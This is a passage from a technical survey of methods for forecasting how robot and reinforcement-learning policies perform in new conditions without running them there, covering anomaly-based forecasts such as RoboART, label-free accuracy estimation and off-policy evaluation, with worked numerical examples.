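Their results show that such a forecast would have been hard. They tested each model on the three subjects it had not trained on, and in nine of the twelve combinations the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's. Training on mathematics gave the largest gain, 25.9 points on general knowledge, while training on other subjects brought little or no gain in mathematics. To get each figure, they had to run the model on problems from the new subject. A program can easily check thousands of such answers, but each result for a warehouse robot would require an attempt on the crowded floor.

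## Predicting from unfamiliar inputs, confidence and agreement between models

Scored attempts in the new conditions are hard to obtain, but observations from those conditions are often easy to collect. Someone can photograph the crowded warehouse floor months before the robot starts work there, or edit old photographs to resemble it. The pictures show how much the floor differs from what the robot's cameras have recorded before, though not whether the robot will succeed. Several methods predict performance from this difference by assuming that an agent fails more often where its inputs look unfamiliar.

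### A green wall and a heavier box

Suppose a robot lifts boxes in front of a white wall. If someone paints the wall green, every camera image becomes unfamiliar, yet the robot may lift the boxes as well as before. If instead the boxes weigh three times as much but look the same, every image is familiar until the robot starts to lift, and it may drop most of the boxes.

The simplest forecast of this kind examines one image per attempt, flags a share α of the images as unfamiliar, and predicts a success rate of 1 − α. The true success rate $D$ consists of the unflagged attempts, minus those that fail, plus the flagged attempts that succeed. Therefore

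$$D - (1 - \alpha) = P(\text{flagged, succeeds}) - P(\text{not flagged, fails}).$$

The forecast is exact whenever these two kinds of mistake are equally common, even if the detector flags the wrong attempts. Suppose the robot succeeds 65% of the time before the change and the detector flags 35% of images. If the green wall raises the flagged share to 95% but doesn't affect the robot's success, the forecast is 5%, which is 60 points too low. If the heavier boxes cut success to 20%, the forecast stays at 65%, which is 45 points too high, because the images look the same as before.

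Measuring unfamiliarity in the policy's internal representation instead of in the image partly fixes the first error, because a network that has learned to ignore walls represents a green wall and a white one in much the same way. No method that uses only images taken before the lift can fix the second error, because light and heavy boxes produce the same images but different outcomes, as in the argument about the two factories.

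### How RoboART makes a forecast

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a forecasting system for robot arms. Red teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses, and RoboART is meant to find them without running the robot in the difficult conditions. The policies learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, from more than 3,000 grasping demonstrations that a motion-planning program generated.

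RoboART starts with the first camera images from normal attempts that were not used to train the policy. An image-editing model follows an instruction, such as adding a black trash can to the edge of the table, to produce four versions of each image. A vision-language model then picks the version that best follows the instruction, or rejects all four. The system edits the overhead and wrist-camera images separately. To imitate a different table height, it zooms in on the part of the image that contains the table. Each new condition has 100 edited observations.

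The next step measures how unfamiliar each edited observation is to the policy. Let φ(o) be the policy's embedding of observation $o$, and let $o_1, \dots, o_k$ be the $k$ normal training observations with the closest embeddings. The anomaly score is the average cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings:

$$s(o) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left( 1 - \frac{\varphi(o) \cdot \varphi(o_j)}{\|\varphi(o)\|\, \|\varphi(o_j)\|} \right).$$

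RoboART then sets a threshold above which a score counts as an anomaly, chosen so that the forecast is correct in normal conditions, where the success rate $R$ is known. It uses *conformal prediction*, which sets limits by ranking new scores among old ones. The threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)R \rceil$-th smallest score among $n$ unedited images held out from training. With 70 images and a success rate of 65%, this is the 47th smallest score. A new normal image is equally likely to fall into any of the 71 places among the 70 old scores, and 24 of those places lie above the threshold. The detector therefore flags it with a probability of 24/71, or 33.8%, which is within the intended limit of 35%.

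This guarantee applies to the number of flags in normal conditions. It does not ensure that the flagged attempts are the ones that fail, and does not cover images from new conditions. Any error in $R$ also affects the threshold. Majumdar and colleagues estimated $R$ from 30 trials per policy, so the estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

Finally, RoboART calculates the share of edited observations above the threshold and subtracts it from 1. It uses only the first image of each attempt, so it avoids the problem that the policy's actions influence most of an agent's embeddings. But it misses anything that becomes visible only later, which is one reason to generate video instead of single images.

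### The test on a real robot

Majumdar and colleagues tested two diffusion policies, which generate a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in steps. One policy could also hand over to a motion planner to approach an object. The twelve new conditions were red, green and blue lighting; red, green and blue table surfaces; each of four distracting objects; a person standing close to the table; and a different table height. The researchers ran each policy at least 20 times in each condition, for more than 500 robot trials in total.

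| | Policy with planner | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, edited images | 10 points | 19 points |
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Mean error, real images | 20 points | 21 points |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |

RoboART correctly predicted some surprising results, including that changing the table height by a few centimetres would reduce a policy's success far more than putting a person near the table. The height change cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. The person is a real-world counterpart of the green wall, a conspicuous visual change that the policy could ignore.

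Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 19 points as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That is fair for a single condition, because the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 11 points. But the 19 points is an average over twelve conditions. If the forecasts had matched the true rates exactly, noise would have produced a mean error of at most about 9 points. Noise could therefore explain most of the first policy's 10-point error but less than half of the second policy's 19-point error.

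The paper does not compare RoboART with predicting the same success rate in every condition. The accuracy of such a constant guess depends on how widely the true rates vary. If the twelve rates were spaced evenly from 10% to 65%, always guessing 37.5% would give a mean error of 15 points, which is larger than RoboART's error for the first policy and smaller than its error for the second. But a forecaster would not know in advance that 37.5% was the best constant. The rank correlations are stronger evidence that RoboART improves on a constant guess, which cannot rank conditions. With twelve conditions they are still imprecise, and a 95% interval around a correlation of 0.7 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

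The accuracy also depends on two settings, the number of neighbours $k$ and the number of normal images in the comparison set. Across the settings that Majumdar and colleagues tried, the mean error ranged from 10 to 23 points for the first policy and from 19 to 25 for the second. The main results use settings with some of the lowest errors, but someone with no trials in the new conditions would not know which settings those were.

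### Real images did not improve the forecast

The edited images have obvious flaws. Edits that colour the lighting leave the shadows unchanged, and an added object may have a different shape in the two camera views. To check whether these flaws explained the error, Majumdar and colleagues repeated the forecasts with real first images from the robot trials. The error doubled to 20 points for the first policy and barely changed for the second, which suggests that editing was not the main source of error.

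Part of the increase is noise, because each forecast now used about 20 images instead of 100. But if the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the smaller sample would raise the first policy's mean error from 10 points to only about 13. The least reliable step seems to be predicting failure from anomalies. Flaws in the edits may even have offset flaws in that step by chance.

The check for the second policy also needed adjusting because the conformal threshold flagged most of the real images from the new conditions. The researchers recalculated the threshold as if the policy's normal success rate were 80% instead of 65%. They suspected that 70 images were too few for that policy's embedding, which contains more than 260,000 numbers. Without results from the robot, a forecaster could not tell whether the detector was flagging most images because the threshold was bad or because the policy was about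 to fail.

### Collecting data where the forecast is worst

Majumdar and colleagues also used RoboART's forecasts to guide further training. They collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the lowest forecasts for the first policy (blue light, a blue table surface and the changed table height), which took roughly an hour per condition. They then continued training the policy on a mixture of 80% old and 20% new data.

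The success rate rose two- to sevenfold in the three conditions. It also rose two- to fivefold under the other colours of light and table surface, for which no data had been collected, and it improved in normal conditions. The large increases partly reflect low starting points, since a rate can rise sevenfold only if it begins below about 14%.

A forecast used to choose where to collect new demonstrations only has to rank conditions, and RoboART ranked conditions better than it predicted absolute rates. But the experiment had no comparison policy trained on the same number of demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the worst conditions. Performance also improved on colours with no new demonstrations, which suggests that any variety in colour might have helped.

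### Detectors built for reinforcement learning

RoboART's calculation does not require a policy trained by imitation. Researchers have built many anomaly detectors for agents trained by reinforcement learning, and these could supply the flags. The usual measure of such a detector is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen moment under changed conditions gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

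*Random network distillation* uses two networks. The first has fixed random parameters. During the agent's training, the second learns to reproduce the first one's output for the states the agent visits. The two outputs nearly match on familiar states and should differ on new ones. In *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Selby and Staley (2022) applied this to an agent that had learned the bat-and-ball game Breakout with PPO on a black background, then changed the background to various shades of grey.

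The standard method did not separate the shades well because the second network still matched the random network on slightly grey backgrounds. Passing the random network's output through a sine function made it harder to imitate and improved the separation. Selby and Staley also smoothed the scores over time and converted each one to the share of normal episodes that would look at least as unusual. In one example with a slightly grey background, this share fell to 0.5% after about 50 steps.

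The experiment tests little besides the green wall case, and the detector flags the change. Selby and Staley report no game scores on the grey backgrounds, so we don't know whether the agent played any worse. They left changes in the game's dynamics, as in the heavier box case, to future work because a detector that relies on the image might miss them.

### Detecting changed dynamics

A detector that predicts the effect of each action can detect a heavier box. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) trained five networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network outputs a bell curve for every measured quantity, and the detector draws 200 guesses from each network. The anomaly score is the squared error of the best of the 1,000 guesses, because one accurate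 guess is enough to show that the change of state was normal. If the box rises less than any of the guesses predicted, the score jumps. By then the robot is already lifting the box in the new conditions, so the detector can warn of a problem during an attempt but can't forecast it beforehand.

Haider and colleagues monitored simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning, and reported the agents' rewards alongside the detection scores. With changes of about 1% to masses or actions, the agents lost at most 1% of their reward and the AUC stayed near 0.5. With severe changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.96. In one task they pushed a robot arm with increasing force, and the AUC rose as the reward fell, so detection scores can track lost reward within a single kind of disturbance.

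Across different disturbances and tasks, they often don't. The table compares some of Haider and colleagues' results. The changes began at a random point in each episode, so the losses understate the effect of a change present from the start.

| Task and change | AUC | Change in return |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, slowly drifting sensor | 1.00 | None |
| CartPole, severe changes to forces, masses or actions | 0.96 | −2% |
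| HalfCheetah, noisy sensors | 0.99 | −29% |
| HalfCheetah, sensor shutdown | 0.99 | −64% |
| LunarLander, miscalibrated sensor | 0.89 | −39% |
| LunarLander, sensor shutdown | 0.87 | −87% |

The detector recognised the drifting sensor perfectly, although the drift did no harm. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the AUC was the same for two faults, although one reduced the return by more than twice as much as the other. An AUC near 1 means that the detector already distinguishes nearly every disturbed moment from normal ones, so a more damaging fault cannot raise the AUC much.

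In an earlier benchmark, detection was weaker where performance fell more. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, ran reinforcement-learning agents in seven simulated tasks with four sensor faults and four changes to the dynamics, such as wind or stronger gravity. They left out changes that made the agent crash at once, because those are easy to detect. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the average return fell from 214 to about 147 with sensor faults and to about 104 with changed dynamics. The average AUC of their four detectors was 0.92 for the sensor faults and 0.80 for the changed dynamics. In all seven tasks, the changed dynamics reduced performance more but were harder to detect, so treating a weaker anomaly signal as a sign of a smaller performance loss would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

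Later benchmarks have concentrated on measuring detection properly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared each anomaly score after a fault with the score at the same moment of a fault-free run, because scores can rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong. One detector's average AUC dropped from 0.90 to 0.54 under this comparison, which means it had mostly been detecting that the episode was nearly over. Among eight detectors tested on a LunarLander agent, the best reached an AUC of 0.999 for noisy sensors but only 0.70 for delayed observations and 0.64 for a fault that weakened the main engine.

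The threshold mattered as much as the score. Haider and colleagues' detector had the highest average AUC in this benchmark, 0.87, but took an average of 272 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm. This was because its threshold was the highest score seen in normal operation. A RoboART-type forecast, which is one minus the share of flagged moments, would have been close to 100% for most of those steps.

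In a follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. Their new detector averaged an AUC of 0.958, against 0.917 for the one by Haider and colleagues. The new detector compares how well one model predicts the next state with how well another reconstructs the previous state. A version with only the forward model did about as well, and they recommend it because it is simpler. They graded the severity of faults by how much the faults altered the recorded states or actions, not by how much return the agent lost, so a higher AUC is progress in detection but not in forecasting return. Danesh and Fern measured return, as did Haider and colleagues, but neither group used the alarms to predict it.

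### Pensieve on unfamiliar networks

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, judged alarms by their effect on an agent's reward. The agent, Pensieve, uses reinforcement learning to choose the picture quality of a streamed video, a few seconds at a time. Its reward rises with picture quality and falls with pauses and sudden changes in quality. The researchers trained it on six sets of network speeds, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial.

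When the test network resembled the training network, Pensieve beat a simple rule based on how much video is already in the buffer. On most of the 30 combinations where the two networks differed, it did worse than this rule, and on some it did worse than a program that chose video quality at random.

Rotman and colleagues added three kinds of alarm, each of which handed control to the simple rule. The first went off when recent network speeds followed an unfamiliar pattern. The second went off when five copies of the agent, trained from different random starting parameters, disagreed about the next action. The third went off when five estimators of future reward, trained in the same way, disagreed. They adjusted the alarms so that all three gave the same streaming quality on familiar networks.

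On unfamiliar networks, every alarm improved on Pensieve alone in the worst, average and median case. The alarm based on disagreement about actions was the least reliable, and its average result was still worse than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the copies had learned different but equally good policies. They would then disagree even on familiar networks, so the alarm had to tolerate a lot of disagreement and missed real problems. The alarm for unfamiliar speeds had the best results in both the average and the worst case.

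These results connect alarms to reward, but they don't predict the agent's own reward, because the score depends on the simple rule once the alarm has sounded. That rule beat Pensieve on most new networks, so an alarm that went off immediately on all of them would have scored well without distinguishing the networks where Pensieve did slightly worse from those where it collapsed.

### Estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels

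For supervised classifiers, researchers have developed methods that do produce a number. *Average thresholded confidence*, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, works like RoboART's threshold but uses the classifier's confidence instead of distance. Let $c(x)$ be the confidence in the answer for input $x$, for example the highest probability that the network gives to any class. The forecaster picks a threshold $t$ so that the share of old test inputs with lower confidence equals the known error rate. The forecast for the new conditions is the share of unlabelled new inputs above the threshold:

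$$P_{\text{old}}(c(x) < t) = \text{error}_{\text{old}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{accuracy}}_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{new}}(c(x) \ge t).$$

If a classifier was right on 90% of the old images, the threshold is the tenth percentile of its confidence on those images. If 25% of the new images fall below it, the forecast accuracy is 75%. The confidences do not have to be accurate probabilities, because the threshold corrects for overconfidence on the old data. As with RoboART, the forecast is right only if two kinds of error balance in the new conditions, so there must be as many wrong answers above the threshold as correct answers below it.

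A different approach uses many classifiers. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted the accuracy of many models on old data against their accuracy on new data. For a range of distribution shifts the points lay close to a straight line, once they had rescaled both axes with the inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ of the cumulative bell curve:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}) \approx a\, \Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}}) + b.$$

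A forecaster who knows $a$ and $b$ can predict any other model's accuracy in the new conditions from its accuracy in the old ones. But fitting the line requires models whose accuracy in the new conditions is already known, and measuring that accuracy requires labels.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for labels by using agreement between networks. Two networks agree on an input if they give the same answer, right or wrong, so anyone can measure agreement without knowing the correct answer. The paper showed that when the accuracies of neural networks lie on a line, the rates of agreement between pairs of networks lie on a line with nearly the same $a$ and $b$. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of the old images and 78% of the new ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 63%. This gives $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, so a network with 95% accuracy on the old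 images should get about 87% on the new ones.

None of these methods can work for every shift. Garg and colleagues prove that without assumptions about the classifier and the shift, nobody can determine accuracy on the new data from labelled old data and unlabelled new data. For example, suppose a hospital changes its definition of a disease. The scans, the classifier's confidence and the agreement between classifiers all stay the same, but accuracy falls.

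The linear relationship also fails in practice for some datasets. Miller and colleagues found that it was much weaker for certain artificially corrupted images and for tissue samples from different hospitals. Baek and colleagues report that agreement usually loses its linear pattern in such cases too, so a forecaster can treat that loss as a warning. But this is an empirical regularity, and the hospital example shows that it cannot hold everywhere.

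Networks can also agree because they share a mistake. Haider and colleagues tested disagreement among their five dynamics models as an anomaly score. In CartPole and the Reacher arm task, it detected severe changes no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.49 and 0.48, while prediction error reached 0.96 and 0.89. They suspect that the models often made similar wrong predictions with high confidence.

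### From single answers to whole attempts

All three papers on estimating accuracy tested classifiers, not reinforcement-learning agents. The Pensieve experiment comes close to testing agreement, but Rotman and colleagues used disagreement to trigger a switch, not to estimate a success rate. Good results on images therefore don't show that these methods can forecast how an agent will perform.

Agreement between agents and confidence in their actions may be unreliable predictors of performance. An image usually has one correct label, but a state can have several equally good actions, so agents can disagree and still succeed. For example, two robot arms that pass an obstacle at different moments may disagree at many steps and both reach the goal. Agents can also agree and fail. Several CoinRun agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end could agree at almost every step, choose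 their actions with high confidence, and all run past a coin that has been moved.

A policy's confidence in an action does not measure the probability of success. A policy may put nearly all its probability on one action when the situation is already hopeless, or split it between two actions that work equally well. Networks that estimate future reward gave misleading estimates in both the edited Amidar games and CoinRun, even though return is the quantity the forecaster wants to predict.

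Even a perfect estimate of the share of wrong actions would not be enough to predict an agent's success rate, which also depends on whether the agent can recover from mistakes. An agent that chooses wrongly at 1% of steps, independently, succeeds in about 37% of 100-step attempts if one wrong action ruins the attempt, but its success rate may be close to 100% if it can recover from most mistakes. The share of wrong actions also depends on which states the agent reaches, so a forecaster cannot measure it on a fixed set of images as one can for a classifier.

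A forecaster could avoid these problems by treating a whole attempt as one answer and plotting many policies' success rates in the old conditions against their success rates in the new ones. But fitting the line would require trials of at least some policies in the new conditions, because task success has no counterpart to agreement that can be measured without running the policies.

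## Predicting from a small amount of data from the target environment

Human drivers or an older robot may have worked on the crowded warehouse floor for months before a new robot starts there. Their logs record what they observed, what they did and, unlike photographs of the floor, how each attempt ended. But the logs cover only their attempts, and the new robot has made none there, or too few to estimate its success rate directly.

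Most methods for using such records come from off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's return from attempts made by a different policy, the *logging policy*.

### Weighting attempts by their actions

Reweighting test results gives more weight to scenarios that are common in use. Importance sampling between policies gives more weight to attempts that the new policy would have been likely to make. Let $\mu(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the logging policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ the same probability for the new policy. An attempt of $T$ steps gets the weight

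$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and the forecast is the average of weight times return over all the logged attempts.

Suppose the robot arm is 15 inches short of its goal, with nothing in the way and time for three moves of 5 inches. It succeeds only if all three moves go forward. The old controller moved forward or back with equal probability, and the new policy moves forward with probability 0.9. Each forward move in the logs multiplies an attempt's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each backward move multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A successful attempt has a weight of 1.8³, or 5.832. One logged attempt in eight succeeded, so the forecast is 5.832/8 = 72.9%, which is the new policy's true success rate, 0.9³.

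### Why long attempts are a problem

The weights multiply, so they become more unequal with every step. In the example, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64 per step. The effective sample size is roughly the number of logged attempts divided by this average. As a share of the logged attempts, it falls as follows.

| Steps per attempt | New policy goes forward 90% of the time | New policy goes forward 55% of the time |
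|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% of attempts count | 97% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 91% |
| 100 | practically none | 37% |

Researchers call this exponential growth the "curse of horizon" (*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, 2025). The last column shows that long attempts are manageable if the two policies are very similar. A deterministic policy is the worst case, because the whole attempt gets zero weight if even one logged action differs from the policy's choice.

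One remedy multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to the step at which it arrives. This makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end, and Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) showed in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that it does not always reduce the variance in other tasks either. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) instead replaces the long product with the ratio of how often the two policies reach a given state at a given step. This ratio can vary much less than the product because many sequences of moves bring the arm to the same position, but the forecaster has to estimate it.

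### Learned values and doubly robust estimates

A forecaster can avoid weights by learning from the logs how the environment responds to each action and then calculating the new policy's return in that model. This usually gives steadier estimates, but any error in the model carries over to the forecast. The *doubly robust* estimator, which *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended from single decisions to sequences, starts from the model's forecast and uses the weights to correct it:

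$$\hat{V}_t = \hat{V}(s_t) + \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)} \left( r_t + \gamma \hat{V}_{t+1} - \hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) \right).$$

Here $\hat{Q}(s, a)$ is the model's estimate of the return after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat{V}(s)$ is the average of $\hat{Q}(s, a)$ over the actions the new policy might take.

In an example with a single decision, a model predicts that moving forward succeeds 80% of the time and moving back 20%. The new policy moves forward 90% of the time, so the model's forecast is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. But moving forward actually succeeds only 60% of the time, so the success rate of logged forward moves is on average 20 points below the model's prediction. Forward moves make up half the log, so each has a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The correction is therefore 0.5 × 1.8 × −20 = −18 points, which lowers the forecast to the correct 56%. With correct weights,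 the estimate is right on average even if the model is bad, and a good model reduces the variance. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this method guided importance sampling.

Robot logs rarely include the action probabilities needed to compute the weights, but *fitted Q-evaluation* doesn't need them. It trains a network to estimate the return after each logged action. The training target for the last action is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For an earlier action, the target is the network's discounted estimate for the next observation, assuming that the new policy chooses the actions from then on.

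*RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to robot policies that act on camera images. For each set of ten simulated tasks, it used 500 human demonstrations and 250 attempts by partly trained imitation policies. A vision-language model judged whether attempts had succeeded, with 97.4% accuracy on the policies' attempts. On the longest tasks, with up to 520 steps, the error in the estimated return was 5.63%, compared with 54.4% for the best competing method, which ran the policy in a learned video model of the environment.

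Such estimates are accurate only where the logs contain the kinds of actions the new policy takes. Time limits also cause errors. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) points out that an attempt cut off while the robot is still trying looks like a failure in the logs, which makes the estimates too low. No family of estimators is best on every task. Deng and colleagues chose theirs because it did well in earlier comparisons, but *Physical AI* reports that on AntMaze, a simulated maze task, only importance sampling consistently had a positive rank correlation with true returns.

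### When the environment changes as well

All these estimators correct for a change of policy. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states the assumption that most of them make, which is that the new policy will run in the same environment that produced the logs.

Suppose the arm's motor is worn at the new site, so a command to move forward works only 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the arm where it is. The new policy's true success rate over three moves is then (0.9 × 0.8)³, or 37.3%. The forecast from the old site's logs is still 72.9%, because the weights account only for differences between the policies' choices. More logs from the old site would make this forecast more precise without correcting it. At the new site, the old controller succeeds in only 6.4% of attempts, so logs from there give the correct forecast, 6.4% × 5.832 = 37.3%, even if nobody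 knows about the motor.

Mixing the old and new logs can be almost as bad as using only the old ones. If 50 attempts at the new site give an estimated success rate of 60% and 950 at the old site give 90%, pooling them gives 88.5%. Estimators that pool everything have lower variance, but they can be badly biased because they ignore differences between sources. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies this trade-off for single-decision problems with little data from the target and more from other sources.

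### Correcting a simulator with recorded data

The old logs would give the right forecast if each weight also included the change in the environment. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the missing factor is

$$\zeta(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(s' \mid s, a)}{P_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s, a)}.$$

For each successful forward move with the worn motor, ζ is 0.8. Multiplying 72.9% by 0.8³ gives 37.3%.

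In *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization*, Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell (2021) use this ratio to correct a simulator, which takes the place of the old environment. They train one network to estimate how much more common each combination of state, action and next state is in the real recordings than in the simulator, and another to do the same for each state and action. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives ζ. The forecaster then runs the new policy in the simulator and weights each reward by the product of the ζ values up to that step.

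Katdare and colleagues prove that the error in ζ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded steps, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Their bound on the forecast's error also grows exponentially with the length of the attempt, so they limited attempts to about 100 steps. If the estimate of ζ is 5% too high at every step, the product of the estimates is 16% too high after three steps and about 130 times the true value after a hundred.

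In simulated tests, the method predicted returns well when the target had different gravity or a robot arm with longer or shorter links, but it became less accurate as the difference in gravity grew. The test on a real Kinova arm used a simple proportional controller rather than a learned policy. Over five goals with ten runs each, the controller's true return was −0.911. The simulator alone predicted −1.181 (about 30% off), and the corrected forecast was −1.095 (about 20% off). The improvement of 0.086 is smaller than the standard deviation of either forecast (0.170 and 0.101), so this is weak evidence that the correction works on real robots.

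As in any importance sampling, no weighting can supply events that the simulator never produces, such as collisions caused by a sticking motor.

### Worst-case forecasts

Without data from the target, a forecaster can assume a limit on ζ instead of estimating it. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the best and worst returns that are possible if the probability of each transition changes by at most a factor of Λ:

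$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{P_{\text{target}}(s' \mid s, a)}{P_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s, a)} \le \Lambda.$$

The worst-case return $Q^-$ after an action follows from an equation that uses only the old environment:

$$Q^-(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \left[ \frac{1}{\Lambda}\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')] + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\Lambda}\right) \text{CVaR}_{\tau}[v(s')] \right], \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{1 + \Lambda}.$$

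Here $v(s')$ is the worst-case return from the next state, and $\text{CVaR}_\tau$ is the average of $v(s')$ over the worst fraction τ of next states. Suppose a step fails 10% of the time and Λ = 2. The worst third of outcomes includes all the failures, and the rest of that third are successes, so its success rate is 70%. The worst-case success rate for the step is ½ × 90% + ½ × 70% = 80%, so the failure rate doubles. In the best case the failure rate halves, and the success rate is 95%. If an attempt succeeds only when three such steps in a row succeed, the forecast success rate of 72.9% becomes a range of 51% to 86%.

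Bennett and colleagues' estimator also provides confidence intervals for the two limits, and some errors in its learned components can only widen the range. But the user has to choose Λ, and old logs cannot show how much the environment will change. The motor never stuck at the old site, and multiplying a zero probability by any finite factor leaves it at zero, so a sticking motor lies outside the range for every finite Λ. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* instead limits the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions of states and actions. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it can allow for states that the logs never contained. The user still has to choose the maximum distance.

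Estimating the worst case in this way is called distributionally robust evaluation. One example, *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (2026), combines a worst-case limit with doubly robust estimation for setting prices. In its tests, pricing policies trained without considering the worst case had much less stable worst-case results.

### Ranking policies by classification

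A score that rises and falls with return is enough for choosing between policies. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) developed one in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*. It applies to tasks that end in success or failure, with agents that choose the action with the highest Q-value (their estimate of future return).

They call an action *feasible* if a perfect policy could still succeed after it, and *catastrophic* if no policy could. Let ε be the average probability per step that the agent makes its first catastrophic choice, and $c$ the largest probability that bad luck makes the situation hopeless after a feasible action. For attempts of $T$ steps,

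$$\text{success rate} \ge 1 - T(\varepsilon + c).$$

If the error rate ε is 1% and there is no bad luck, the agent succeeds at least 90% of the time over ten steps, but this lower bound falls to zero over 100 steps.

The logs don't say which actions were catastrophic, because one bad action is enough to spoil an attempt full of good ones. But every action in a successful attempt must have been feasible. Irpan and colleagues therefore check whether the agent's Q-values are higher for actions from successful attempts than for logged actions in general. Their *SoftOPC* score is the difference:

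$$\text{SoftOPC} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{successful attempts}}[Q(s, a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all attempts}}[Q(s, a)].$$

The method gives the same score to an agent that overestimates every return by the same amount as to one that estimates returns correctly. This is useful because such overestimates don't change which action the agent chooses. The method needs only logs of what happened in the target environment, not action probabilities or a model of the dynamics.

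The main test used a robot arm that picks objects out of a bin, guided by a camera. Irpan and colleagues compared 15 models trained by reinforcement learning, seven of them purely in simulation. They scored each model on 4,000 recorded real grasps, 40% of them successful, and measured true success rates, which ranged from 17% to 91%, with separate sets of objects. SoftOPC scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true rates and an R² of 0.91, meaning a straight line through the scores accounted for 91% of the variation in success. The best rank correlation among the three older scores was 0.50. One of these had a rank correlation of about 0.8 in simulated grasping, so a score that predicted well in simulation did not necessarily predict well on the robot.

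Converting the score to a success rate again requires some models with known success rates in the target environment. Even then, with an R² of 0.91, errors are about 30% as large as the spread in success rates between models. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a typical error would be 7 or 8 points.

SoftOPC was weaker when chance played a larger part. In a version of the video game Pong that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, the rank correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.58 as the chance of repetition rose from zero to 25%. In a small artificial task where a random action replaced the agent's choice 60% of the time, the correlation was 0.18. The paper's reviewers for NeurIPS (2019), a machine-learning conference, liked the approach, but their main concern was how restrictive the setting is.

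### The transfer metric

Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020), in *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, rank policies without using rewards or outcomes from the target at all. They train a second network beside the policy, in the same simulator and on the same data. This network receives the recent states and actions and gives a probability for each possible change in the state. Then they test it on a fixed set of recordings from the real robot. The *transfer metric* is the average negative log-probability that the network $f_\theta$ gives to what really happened:

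$$M = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log f_\theta(s_{t+1} - s_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

A lower value is better. The recordings can come from any policy, even a poor one, and the same recordings can be used for every policy being compared.

The metric tests the prediction network, not the policy. Zhang and colleagues assume that if training in simulation has prepared the prediction network for the real world, it has also prepared the policy. They gave both networks the same architecture and training settings to make this more likely. Still, the robot may behave in ways that the prediction network predicts incorrectly but the policy handles easily.

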